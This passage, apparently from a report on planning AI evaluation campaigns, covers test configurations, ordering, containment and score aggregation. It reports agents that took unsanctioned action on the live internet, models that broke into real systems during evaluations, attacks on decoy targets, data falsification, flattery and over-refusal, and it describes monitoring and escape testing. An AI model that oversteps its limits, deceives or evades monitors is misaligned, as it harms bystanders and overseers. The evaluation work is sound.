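In another cyber test, AISI ran one challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Some of these actions involved GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled. According to SecurityBrief UK, AISI stressed that the configurations were not commercially available, so 10 in 122 is not a failure rate for any public product. But such configurations can still do harm, so organisers need to know how safely a configuration with reduced safeguards behaves before they give it internet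 access.

A user study, by contrast, needs to test the full system, because people who pay for an assistant get its system prompt, its filters and the filters' mistakes along with the model's answers. If the testers show people answers from the model alone, the votes won't reflect the effect of a classifier that wrongly blocks one harmless question in twenty.

### Stating the configuration and repeating some tests

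Since the configurations will differ, the report has to state which one produced each number. This is especially important for Astra, because outside testers worked with different versions. Gray Swan, a firm that tests resistance to attack, tested a checkpoint with safeguards enabled, while Apollo Research, which tests for deception, tested a near-final version. OpenAI also simulated Astra's work in Codex, its coding product, using past tasks from its own staff.

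| Test of Astra | Configuration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 games | Standard harness, maximum effort | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 games | Provider Adapter harness, high effort | 99.9% |
| Harmful outcomes in simulated offices | Without confirmation policy | 3.4% |
| Harmful outcomes in simulated offices | With confirmation policy | 3.0% |
| Gray Swan's prompt injections, 15 attempts each | Checkpoint with safeguards enabled | 8.5% attack success rate |
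| SecureBio's virology test | Pre-release checkpoint, production classifiers off | 57.8%, leaving out refused questions |
| Apollo's test for falsified data | Near-final checkpoint | 0.17% of runs |
| Serious misbehaviour in simulated Codex tasks | Production harness and system prompt | 0.063% of tasks |

A campaign's own table should also give the tools, token budget and date for every row. Even this short version keeps a reader from assuming that the 99.9% and the 8.5% came from the same system.

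To find out whether the pairing would have been roughly right, which the table can't show, the organisers need to repeat a small set of tests on every configuration, say 200 capability tasks, 200 attacks and 200 harmless requests. In the invented example above, the full tracks measured capability without safeguards and safety with them. The repeated tests would supply the other two numbers, showing that the product solves 55% of the tasks and that 30% of attacks succeed against the unguarded system.

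A set of this size catches only large differences. With 200 tasks and a success rate near 80%, the difference between two configurations has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, though comparing them task by task usually narrows it. That is precise enough to detect the 36-point harness gap on ARC-AGI-3. Differences in rare failures are much harder to detect. Telling a rate of 3.4% from one of 3.0% would take roughly 15,000 tasks per configuration. Where a rare failure would be serious, a small repeated set isn't enough, so the organisers have to run the full safety track on the configuration that people will use.

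## The order of the tests

The organisers can run the full safety track on the configuration that people will use only after the developer has stopped changing it. The full track therefore comes last, but there are good reasons to do some safety testing early.

Organisers can use capability results to decide which safety tests they need. If a model can't write a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw), there is no need to spend a month testing whether it would refuse to. Organisers can also use cheap automatic tests to decide where to send expensive experts. Before an agent attempts a hacking task, someone has to check that it can't get out of the test environment. Studies with volunteers take months, so they have to start early. Whenever the developer repairs a fault, the earlier results are for a previous version of the system.

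These reasons conflict. If a study starts early, the volunteers use a version of the model that later repairs will replace. The strength of containment needed depends on how well the agent can attack, which nobody knows before testing it. Refusals can hide what a model can do, so tests of dangerous abilities should be run before the model learns to refuse, or on a helpful-only version. Tests of refusals can only be run after it has learned to refuse.

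The laboratory-knowledge test on which Astra refused so many questions is an example. OpenAI uses the expert baseline as a warning threshold, and Astra exceeds it only when refusals count as correct. A campaign that used the raw score to decide whether Astra needed more biology safety tests would have skipped them because the model had refused to answer.

### A cheap screen before expensive experts

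Suppose a campaign covers 20 risk areas and the model poses a real risk in 4 of them, though the organisers don't know which. An expert study costs $20,000 per area and, for simplicity, is always right. An automatic screen costs $500 per area. It catches 90% of the real risks and wrongly flags 25% of the other areas.

On average, the screen flags 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 real risks and raises 0.25 × 16 = 4 false alarms, so experts study 7.6 areas. The screen costs $10,000 and the expert studies cost $152,000, for a total of $162,000. Having experts study all 20 areas would cost $400,000.

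With this saving, the campaign misses 0.4 real risks on average. If the screen's misses are independent, the chance of missing at least one real risk is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The campaign saves $238,000, or $595,000 per missed risk. That is worthwhile if a missed risk means some rude answers, but not if it means help with a pathogen. For the serious areas, the organisers can make the screen more sensitive. If it caught 98% of real risks and wrongly flagged half of the areas without one, about 12 areas would go to experts, the total cost would be about $248,000, and the average number of missed risks would fall to 0.08.

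All this assumes that the screen and the experts test the same model. Suppose instead that the organisers save time by screening an earlier version, when only 2 of the 4 risks have appeared. The other 2 emerge with later training, so the screen can flag them only by accident, which happens 25% of the time.

| | Screen on the final version | Screen on the earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Real risks present at screening | 4 | 2 |
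| Areas sent to experts, on average | 7.6 | 6.3 |
| Total cost | $162,000 | $136,000 |
| Real risks missed in the final version, on average | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Chance of missing at least one | 34% | 95% |

The campaign with the outdated screen costs less and finds fewer problems, so it looks like a success to the people running it. Rerunning the screen on the final version would cost $10,000, half the price of one expert study.

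### OpenAI's sequence on paper

Developers' safety policies commonly state when tests must happen, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out an order in some detail. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, and defines two levels of capability in each area. A model at the High level makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and a model at the Critical level opens a new one. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

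The sequence runs as follows:

1. Every covered model goes through automated tests, which OpenAI calls Scalable Evaluations. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chooses beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached a level.
2. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. It can find that the model has crossed the level, find that it hasn't, or ask for more evidence.
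3. The extra evidence comes from Deep Dives, such as attacks by human experts, laboratory studies and tests by outside organisations.
4. If the model has crossed a level, OpenAI chooses safeguards and measures how well they work.
5. The committee recommends release, more testing of the safeguards, or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership decides.

A High model needs its safeguards before release. A Critical model needs them during development too, because it could do damage inside the company.

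This process resembles the screening example, with a committee between the automated tests and the experts, and it can fail in the same way. If all the automated scores stay below their thresholds, the committee may recommend no further action, and then no expert looks at the model. To reduce this risk, OpenAI runs the automated tests on a version that rarely refuses, treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do, and plans periodic Deep Dives to check the automated tests.

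A screen can also fail by flagging everything. Astra scored above the threshold on three of OpenAI's four biology tests for the High level, and OpenAI thinks two of those three may be saturated. If the screen in the invented example flagged all 20 areas, the campaign would cost $410,000, more than it would with no screen.

The order isn't strict. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a level, without waiting for the committee's finding. The sequence also doesn't cover a whole joint campaign, because it deals only with severe harm and doesn't require anyone to find out whether users like the answers.

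### Astra from first warning to release

OpenAI used that early start with Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out the Critical cyber level, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. OpenAI did not wait for a firm finding before it tightened isolation, paused Astra work that didn't meet the new security requirements, and scaled up its testing of safeguards. As a result, steps that are set out in sequence ran at the same time.

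Eleven days later, many of Astra's training runs and tests were still on hold. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), safety and alignment work would move to the more secure environments first. The company also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on hold while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards. It restarted the large run on 28 August.

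OpenAI formally declared Astra Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), and declared its safeguards sufficient in the same post. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI suspected contamination, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, and Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led tests, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The rollout began on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

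OpenAI sensibly began strengthening the safeguards before the formal finding. Waiting would have either delayed the release by weeks or left the safeguards barely tested at release.

The episode also exposes a weakness in gating by capability result, because a developer that judges its own model has some say in when its duties begin. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. "Cannot rule out" falls short of a finding that a model is Critical, so the rule did not clearly apply in August, and smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and on 18 August it was still promising a revision.

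Some tests were unfinished when Astra came out. AISI had not finished testing whether Astra can evade monitoring when it works as an agent, and it noted that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. OpenAI says that further laboratory studies with people may still change Astra's biology rating. This delay is tolerable because OpenAI already treats the model as High in biology and applies the matching safeguards. It would have been dangerous if OpenAI had left the safeguards off while waiting for the studies.

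OpenAI has since added more checks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes research, internal use and public release as separate stages, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI holds back a model that falls short, as it has done with GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Containment before agents

Some of OpenAI's caution came from an accident. In July 2026 its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal benchmark test, for which OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals of cyber requests. Astra was not one of those models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. Misconfigured tests had let the agents reach real organisations, and Anthropic afterwards halted external cyber evaluations.

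A set-up mistake in most tests makes a result unreliable, but when the test involves a capable agent, it can harm people who never agreed to take part. The danger is greatest in tests of maximum capability, which run without safeguards, so only the test environment can contain the agent. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

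So the environment needs testing before the agent does. A person or an older model can first try to reach the internet from inside it. The testers can then put the new model in a sealed copy of the environment with decoy targets and see whether it goes after them. OpenAI did this with the hardest tasks from the benchmark involved in the July incident. Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra did so in none.

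Testers still need containment after a clean result on the decoys, because that result measures what a model tends to do, not what it can do. Astra could attack the decoys when testers told it to. Testers also can't judge the danger from the task alone. While working on the new set of 20 published flaws, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. An environment strong enough only for exercises with known flaws might not have contained it.

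Nobody can fully test containment for a new model without using that model, so the best approach is to proceed in small steps and assume the worst at each one. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape its research environments. It also monitors every evaluation that gives tools to a model at least as capable as Sol. This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. That is a large increase for a routine test, but a break-in could do much more damage.

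### A biology trial that outlasted its models

Collecting evidence from human participants can take too long for any of these schedules. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to LLMs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet.

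Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The difference could easily be due to chance. The LLM group looked better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The models may still have helped despite this result. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them, but they saw so few successes that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they later combined all the tasks, they estimated that LLMs multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

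The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and the paper appeared almost six months later, on 18 February 2026. By then newer models had superseded the ones in the trial. The system under test also changed during the trial, because the LLM group received GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

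A study like this can't be used to decide whether to release the models it tests, but it can check the cheap tests used for that decision. The researchers had picked models with strong scores on biology benchmarks, including SecureBio's virology test. OpenAI screens its models with the same test, using a warning threshold of 31%, and Astra scored 55.78%. If models score well on such a test but novices still gain little from them, the test is producing false alarms about novices. The trial is weak evidence of that because so few people finished, and its models were much older than Astra. A campaign can reasonably keep the low threshold until better evidence is available.

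### Running the tracks in parallel

The main argument for running all three tracks at once is that it saves time. If the capability track takes two weeks, the safety track four and the human-judgement track eight, they take fourteen weeks in sequence and eight in parallel. The difference matters when a new model may replace the one under test. There is also a precedent for starting early. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reports that more than 100 outside red teamers had access to successive versions of GPT-4o for several months before release, while it was still training the model and adding safeguards.

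If the evaluations run at the same time, the organisers can't use the results of one to plan the others. Without a capability result, they don't know which safety areas need experts, so they either guess or pay the full $400,000 for experts in all 20. If the safety track leads to a repair in week four, the volunteers will have spent half of their eight weeks using the old version. Pooling their ratings from before and after the repair would give a score for a mixture of two systems.

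The order of the tests matters more if someone will act on the results during the campaign. NIST's ARIA pilot was a measurement exercise. The draft *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) requires every application to go through all three levels of testing, whatever happens at the first. It also requires that the application can return to a starting state that stays the same throughout. Under those rules the levels can run in almost any order, but a developer that is still repairing its model doesn't have that freedom.

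A developer can work in rounds. It freezes a version, runs the quick capability, safety and human-judgement tests on it in parallel, makes all the repairs together, and freezes the next version. Making ten repairs in one round puts the earlier results out of date once instead of ten times. Long studies with people can start on an early version if the report gives their dates and a shorter study repeats the main questions on the final version. Containment checks are the exception because they have to come before any agent gets powerful tools.

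### What to repeat after a repair

Repeating the tests that a system failed isn't enough, because a developer can train a model to resist the exact attacks in a test and leave it open to others. OpenAI therefore repeats old jailbreaks and also runs new attacks. In its fixed sets of jailbreaks, half of the prompts come from an attacking model that played no part in producing Astra's training data. Using only old attacks also favours the new model, since testers collected many of them because they had worked on its predecessors. OpenAI says this is why earlier models score low on its fixed sets.

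Repairs can also break what already worked. OpenAI warned that Astra's new safeguards might stop legitimate work, including long tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Business Standard reported in November 2026 that Anthropic advises developers to test for unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. A set of harmless questions is a good start, but it won't catch every problem that repairs cause for an agent.

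Suppose a new monitor wrongly stops 1% of an agent's harmless steps, independently at each step, and a stopped task counts as a failure. An agent that used to finish 80% of its 50-step tasks would now finish 80% × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 48%. The same monitor would lower the agent's score on single questions by less than one percentage point. Capability tests, especially long ones, therefore belong on the list of tests to run after a safety repair.

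Human-judgement tests belong there too. A model can pass the over-refusal test by answering a harmless question, yet still lecture the user on responsible behaviour. Further training can also change a model's manner unintentionally, as OpenAI found in 2025 when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users.

How much to repeat depends on what the developer changed.

| Repair | Results that should still hold | Tests to repeat |
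|---|---|---|
| More training of the model | None for certain | All three tracks, including dangerous capabilities |
| A new classifier or monitor around the model | Tests that ran without classifiers or monitors | Attacks, harmless requests, long agent tasks, a user study of the full product |
| A new system prompt | Tests that ran without a system prompt | Refusals, conduct when acting alone, ordinary tasks, votes or ratings |
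| Limits on who may use a feature | Results for people whose access stays the same | Attacks and ordinary tasks at each level of access |

OpenAI's framework leaves more to judgement. It calls for new testing when a change in how a model is deployed means the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. A version that OpenAI fine-tunes from a model below the High level ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant rise in capability. That may be enough for catastrophic risks, but a repair can raise a model's over-refusal rate or make its answers worse without making it more capable.

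When the tests are repeated, the attacks and the harmless requests should come first, because they are quick and a failure in either means another repair. Long agent tasks come next. The user study goes last because it takes longest and any further repair would make its results out of date.

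## Putting different scores on one scale

After the user study on the final version, the campaign has the share of tasks solved, the share of attacks that worked, and a rating fitted to people's votes. To produce a single ranking, the organisers have to convert these to a common scale. Several conversions are in use, and the choice between them can affect which model ranks first.

Three invented models will serve as the example.

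| Model | Accuracy | Attack success rate | Bradley–Terry rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 20% | 1460 |
| Q | 80% | 8% | 1450 |
| R | 70% | 2% | 1380 |

P is the most capable and R resists attacks best. P should beat Q in only 51% of votes, while Q should beat R in about 60%.

### What each kind of score allows

An ordinal scale gives only an order. A four-star film is better than a two-star film, but not necessarily twice as good, and the step from one star to two may be larger than the step from three to four. On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts, although the zero and the unit are conventions. In Celsius, the step from 10° to 20° equals the step from 20° to 30°, but 20° is not twice as warm as 10°. A ratio scale, such as weight, also has a true zero, so ratios are meaningful too.

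A 1–7 rating is ordinal, meaning that its grades have an order but the distances between them are undefined. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a mean requires meaningful differences, which ordinal criteria lack. If three people rate one answer 4, 4 and 4, and another 2, 2 and 7, the first has the higher mean, 4 against 3.67. If the top grade were worth 10 instead of 7, the second would lead with 4.67, even though nobody's opinion had changed. Averaging is still safe if one model has a larger share of ratings at or above each grade from 2 to 7, because that model then has the higher mean whatever numbers are assigned to the grades, as long as their order is kept.

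Safety tests also often use ordinal grades. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) grades test conversations from 0, the most severe failure, to 4, and rescales the average to run from 0 to 100. Four conversations graded 3 score 75, as do three graded 4 and one graded 0. Because a high mean can hide a severe failure, the paper reports the share of zeros separately.

Only the differences between Bradley–Terry ratings matter, so they form an interval scale, and the ratio of 1460 to 1380 means nothing.

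An attack success rate has a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that P lets through ten times as many attacks as R. Accuracy also has a true zero when it counts tasks solved, but it supports much weaker claims about skill, because the last ten questions on a test may be far harder than the ten before them.

Testers can compare scores on a ratio scale by difference or by ratio, and the choice can change which improvement is larger. The attack success rate is 20% for P, 8% for Q and 2% for R. The improvement from P to Q is larger by difference (12 points against 6), but the improvement from Q to R is larger by ratio (a factor of 4 against 2.5). Gautam and colleagues compare their safety scores by difference, and note that relative or logarithmic comparisons may suit some uses better.

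### Scales made from the models in the campaign

Min–max scaling gives the best model on each track a 1 and the worst a 0, and places the others in proportion:

$$x' = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

Where lower is better, the numerator becomes $x_{\max} - x$. Q's accuracy of 80% is halfway between 70% and 90%, so it scores 0.5. Its attack success rate scores (20 − 8)/18, or 0.667, and its rating scores 70/80, or 0.875, for a mean of 0.681. Q ranks narrowly ahead of P, which scores 1, 0 and 1, for a mean of 0.667. R scores 0, 1 and 0, for a mean of 0.333.

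In these figures, the drop from 20% to 8% counts as twice the drop from 8% to 2%. A tester who thinks in ratios can take the logarithm of the attack success rate before scaling it. Q's score on that track then falls from 0.667 to 0.398 and its mean falls to 0.591, so P wins. Both treatments are legitimate on a ratio scale, but the logarithm of zero is undefined, so if R had let no attack through, the tester would have to pick a small number to stand in for zero.

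A z-score measures how far a model is from the average of the group, in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{x - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The sign flips for attack success. The mean z-scores are 0.24 for P, 0.28 for Q and −0.52 for R, so Q wins again.

Converting scores to ranks discards the distances between them. P ranks first, third and first on the three tracks, for a mean rank of 1.67. Q ranks second on every track, for a mean of 2.00, and R's mean is 2.33. P wins, partly because its lead of 10 rating points counts as a full place.

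The mean win rate, which Stanford's HELM used for years, is the share of the other models that a model beats, averaged over the tests. P beats both other models on accuracy, neither on attack success and both on votes, so its mean win rate is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.667. Q has 0.5 and R has 0.333. Without ties, the mean win rate gives the same order as mean ranks, because with *n* models it equals (*n* − mean rank)/(*n* − 1).

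### A weak model changes the winner

A fourth model, S, is then added to the campaign, with an accuracy of 70%, an attack success rate of 80% and a rating of 1380. It ties with R on two tracks and is far worse than every other model on the third, so nobody would choose it.

With S in the group, min–max scaling gives P 0.923 and Q 0.766. P now beats Q by a wide margin, although neither model has changed.

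The reversal happens because min–max scaling makes the full range of each track worth 1. Before S was added, 20 points of accuracy were worth as much as 18 points of attack success, so one point of accuracy was worth 0.9 points of attack success. S stretches the range of attack success rates to 78 points, so a point of accuracy is now worth 3.9 points of attack success, and P's weakness against attacks lowers its score less. Z-scores fail in the same way because S also increases the standard deviation of the attack success rates. They now give P 0.96 and Q 0.60.

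Adding S doesn't change the order by mean rank, but adding other models can. Suppose two models join instead of S. Both are worse than R on accuracy and votes, and their attack success rates are 12% and 15%, so both are worse than Q on every track. They push P from third to fifth on attack success, which raises its mean rank to 2.33. Q's mean rank stays at 2.00, so Q takes the lead.

Gordienko and colleagues found the same effect in real data from HELM. On a test of world history, they ranked 15 models by their average rank for accuracy, speed and length of output. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. When they added a version of Llama 2 that was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Opus dropped to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. Adding a model caused this kind of flip in 44 of the 57 subjects.

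Trivial changes will probably affect the overall ranking more in a joint campaign than in an ordinary benchmark. Zhang and Hardt compared 18 benchmarks in *Inherent Trade-Offs Between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* and found that the more differently the tasks rank the models, the more trivial changes affect the overall ranking. The organisers of a joint campaign choose tracks that are likely to rank models differently, since otherwise one track would be enough.

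HELM's developers gave up the mean win rate. Xu, Mai and Liang (2025), in *HELM Capabilities*, explain that a model's result depends on which other models it is compared with, and that small differences in scores can invert ranks. They now average the scores directly. Four of their five tests produce a score from 0 to 1. The fifth produces a rating from 1 to 10, so they subtract 1 and divide by 9.

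### Scales that a new entrant can't move

The HELM conversion is min–max scaling with endpoints set by the test rather than the models, so a new model can't change them. Accuracy and attack success have natural endpoints at 0% and 100%, but a Bradley–Terry rating has none.

One way to put different scores on one scale is to compare each model with a reference model. For a percentage, the tester can subtract the reference model's score or divide by it. For a rating, the natural choice is the model's expected share of wins against the reference, calculated with the Bradley–Terry formula.

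Against a reference rated 1400, P should win 58.6% of votes, Q 57.1% and R 47.1%. The mean of accuracy, attacks resisted and expected wins is then 0.762 for P, 0.764 for Q and 0.717 for R. Adding S doesn't change these numbers as long as the organisers keep the existing ratings fixed. However, the method assumes that a point on one track is worth the same as a point on any other.

The reference point for a scale must also stay fixed. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) rates models on office work using paired comparisons by AI judges. In June it set human performance at 1000, and Claude Fable 5 led with 1818. For version 2.1 of the test, the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* instead sets a DeepSeek model at 1600. A rating of 1600, which in June meant that a model was far above the human baseline, now means that it is level with the DeepSeek model.

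A reference also becomes less useful as models improve, because the leading models' expected shares of wins against a weak reference are nearly the same. If the June ratings follow the usual 400-point formula, Fable 5 should beat the human baseline 99.1% of the time, and a model rated 100 points higher should beat it 99.5% of the time.

Another conversion avoids this by using log odds. A model that solves 90% of its tasks has odds of 9 to 1, and its log odds are the natural logarithm of 9, or 2.20. Bradley–Terry ratings are already log odds, scaled so that every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so all three tracks can be expressed as log odds. R resists 98% of attacks, so its odds are 49 to 1 and its score on that track is 3.89. R came last under every other method but ranks first under this one, with a mean of 1.54 over the three tracks, compared with 1.37 for Q and 1.31 for P.

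| Method | P | Q | R | Leader | Leader after S joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min–max scaling | 0.667 | 0.681 | 0.333 | Q | P |
| Min–max, logarithm of attack success | 0.667 | 0.591 | 0.333 | P | P |
| Mean z-score | 0.24 | 0.28 | −0.52 | Q | P |
| Mean rank (lower is better) | 1.67 | 2.00 | 2.33 | P | P |
| Mean win rate | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | P | P |
| Fixed endpoints and a reference model | 0.762 | 0.764 | 0.717 | Q | Q |
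| Mean log odds | 1.31 | 1.37 | 1.54 | R | R |

All of these use equal weights, and different weights would change the results again. The log-odds method is unaffected by S, but it assumes that doubling the odds is worth the same on every track and at every level. It is also sensitive to chance where failures are rare. If R's 2% comes from 50 attacks, only one attack succeeded, and a second success would lower R's mean log odds to about 1.30, below both P and Q.

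Pairwise majority doesn't need a common scale, because it ranks one model above another if it does better on more tracks. P beats Q by two tracks to one, and S can't change that. However, these rankings can be circular. On a HELM logic test, Gordienko and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each on two of three criteria. They found such circles in 51 of 57 subjects.

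The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule that uses only rankings is free of such faults. Suppose a rule has to work for every possible pattern of results, with at least three models and at least two criteria. If it always gives a consistent ranking, places a model above any other that it beats on every criterion, and compares two models without regard to the rest, then a single criterion must decide the whole ranking.

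Gordienko and colleagues looked for patterns in real results that prevent majorities from forming a circle. In one pattern, the models can be put in a single order so that, on every criterion, scores only get worse moving away from the best model in either direction. The order P, Q, R meets this condition, so the majorities among these three can't form a circle. In the HELM data, the condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and criteria. Organisers can check their own results for it in minutes. Even when it holds, majorities still don't reflect the size of a lead, so P's lead of 10 rating points over Q counts as much as Q's 12-point advantage against attacks.

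### Item response theory

The methods so far start from a finished score for each track. Item response theory (IRT), which comes from the design of exams for people, starts from the individual questions. It places models and questions on one latent scale, meaning a scale that nobody observes directly and a program infers from the pattern of answers. In the common two-parameter version, the chance that a model passes a question is

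$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty, the ability at which a model passes half the time. The discrimination *a* determines how sharply the chance of passing rises around that ability. With *a* = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula for a contest between the model and the question, in different units.

This makes scores comparable when models have answered different questions. Suppose one model answers 60% of a set of hard questions correctly, with *b* = 1, and another answers 75% of an easy set correctly, with *b* = −1, and *a* = 1 for every question. The first model's ability is 1 + ln(0.6/0.4), or 1.41, and the second's is −1 + ln(0.75/0.25), or 0.10, so the first model is better despite its lower accuracy.

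Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied the method to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 models, counting a safe response as a correct answer. A question is most informative when the model has an even chance of passing it, so they chose each question based on the model's answers so far. For several of the benchmarks, this let them estimate a model's score from about ten questions instead of hundreds or more than a thousand.

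In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) treat whole benchmarks as the questions. They fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, although few of the models had scores on the same benchmarks. GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, so o1-mini, at 2.16, is about halfway between them. The fit does not determine the scale's zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set both by convention, using an easy benchmark, WinoGrande. The result is therefore an interval scale.

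The research group Epoch AI publishes an index built with the same approach. The group says that a single value is meaningless by itself, but that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This equivalence depends on the S-shaped curve in the formula, because a differently shaped curve would space the models differently.

With IRT, adding new models and refitting can still change every model's ability estimate, because the questions' difficulties are estimated from the models in the fit. Ability estimates stay fixed only if the testers freeze the questions' parameters. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) instead rates what each question demands on general scales, which makes the ability scale absolute rather than relative to a group of models. It covers 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

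The larger limitation is the assumption that one number describes a model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false for capability, but assume it for simplicity. Claude models did better than the fit predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. The assumption fits safety very poorly. In the data from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, one factor explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles requests that are harmful only in context. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly at answering harmless ones.

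If one latent scale can't represent eight safety benchmarks, it is unlikely to represent accuracy, attack success and human votes together. Item response theory (IRT) can give a campaign a sound scale within each ability, but the organisers need another method to combine those scales.

### Tests that nearly every model passes

Every method that divides by the spread of the scores exaggerates small differences when the spread is tiny. Suppose three models face 500 harmful requests and refuse 99.2%, 99.4% and 99.8% of them, which means they fail to refuse 4, 3 and 1. Min–max scaling turns these rates into 0, 0.33 and 1, so a difference of three requests counts as much as the 20-point gap in accuracy between P and R.

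The differences may be pure chance. If all three models had a true refusal rate of 99.5%, they would still fail different numbers of requests about 96% of the time, and min–max scaling would then produce scores of 0 and 1 that reflect only chance. Z-scores and ranks also exaggerate such differences.

Such tests are common. *Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) ran 26 models on a large collection of safety tasks in December 2024. The average score on a task ranged from 0.31 to 0.99, and was above 0.9 for about a third of the tasks. In 2026, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues still had to discard questions on which every model did the same. For capability, *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) reports that leading models approach a ceiling near 95% on HellaSwag, an older test of common sense.

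Hudson (Commonwealth Bank of Australia) uses a method that automatically gives less weight to benchmarks near their ceiling. It treats each benchmark as a set of contests between models, in which the higher score wins, and converts the wins into ratings. A benchmark's weight depends partly on how far apart the scores of its ten best recent models are, so a test they all pass counts for almost nothing. The drawback of using contests is that a win by 0.1 points counts as much as a win by 30.

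Giving less weight to a test on which the top models score about the same makes sense for a bank choosing among leading models by capability, but it could be dangerous for a safety test. If ten models refuse 99% of harmful requests and an eleventh refuses 60%, the test still gets very little weight because the eleventh isn't among the ten best, and its failure barely affects the ranking. A scale with fixed endpoints avoids this problem because the eleventh model still scores 39 points lower, however close together the others are. However, a drop in failures from 0.8% to 0.2% looks trivial on such a scale, although it prevents three quarters of the harmful answers. Confirming a drop of that size takes roughly 2,200 requests per model, many more than most safety tests have.

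When top scores bunch near the maximum, a harder test is often a better remedy than a different formula. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues saw signs of this saturation in *HELM Safety*. They also ran nine models on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, with and without automatically generated attack text. Without the attacks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.981 and Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.913, a gap of 0.068. With them, the scores were 0.879 and 0.625, a gap of 0.254, and Haiku fell behind GPT-4o mini.

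### Whether capability and safety share a unit

A basic objection to this arithmetic is that the scores have no common unit. A point of accuracy is a task done correctly, while a point of attack success is a harmful act that someone got the system to perform, so their average measures nothing. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) notes that taking a mean implies that all the metrics are of the same kind. Converting the scores to a range of 0 to 1 doesn't make them so. The invented models P, Q and R support the objection, since each wins under some reasonable method.

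The usual reply is that people have to choose anyway, and every choice implies an exchange rate, even if nobody calculates it. A firm that picks P over Q accepts 12 more successful attacks per hundred to get 10 more correct tasks per hundred. If the firm ignores votes, a point of accuracy must be worth at least 1.2 points of attack success to it. A firm that picks R over Q values a point of accuracy at no more than 0.6 points of attack success. Q is the right choice for a firm whose rate falls between those two.

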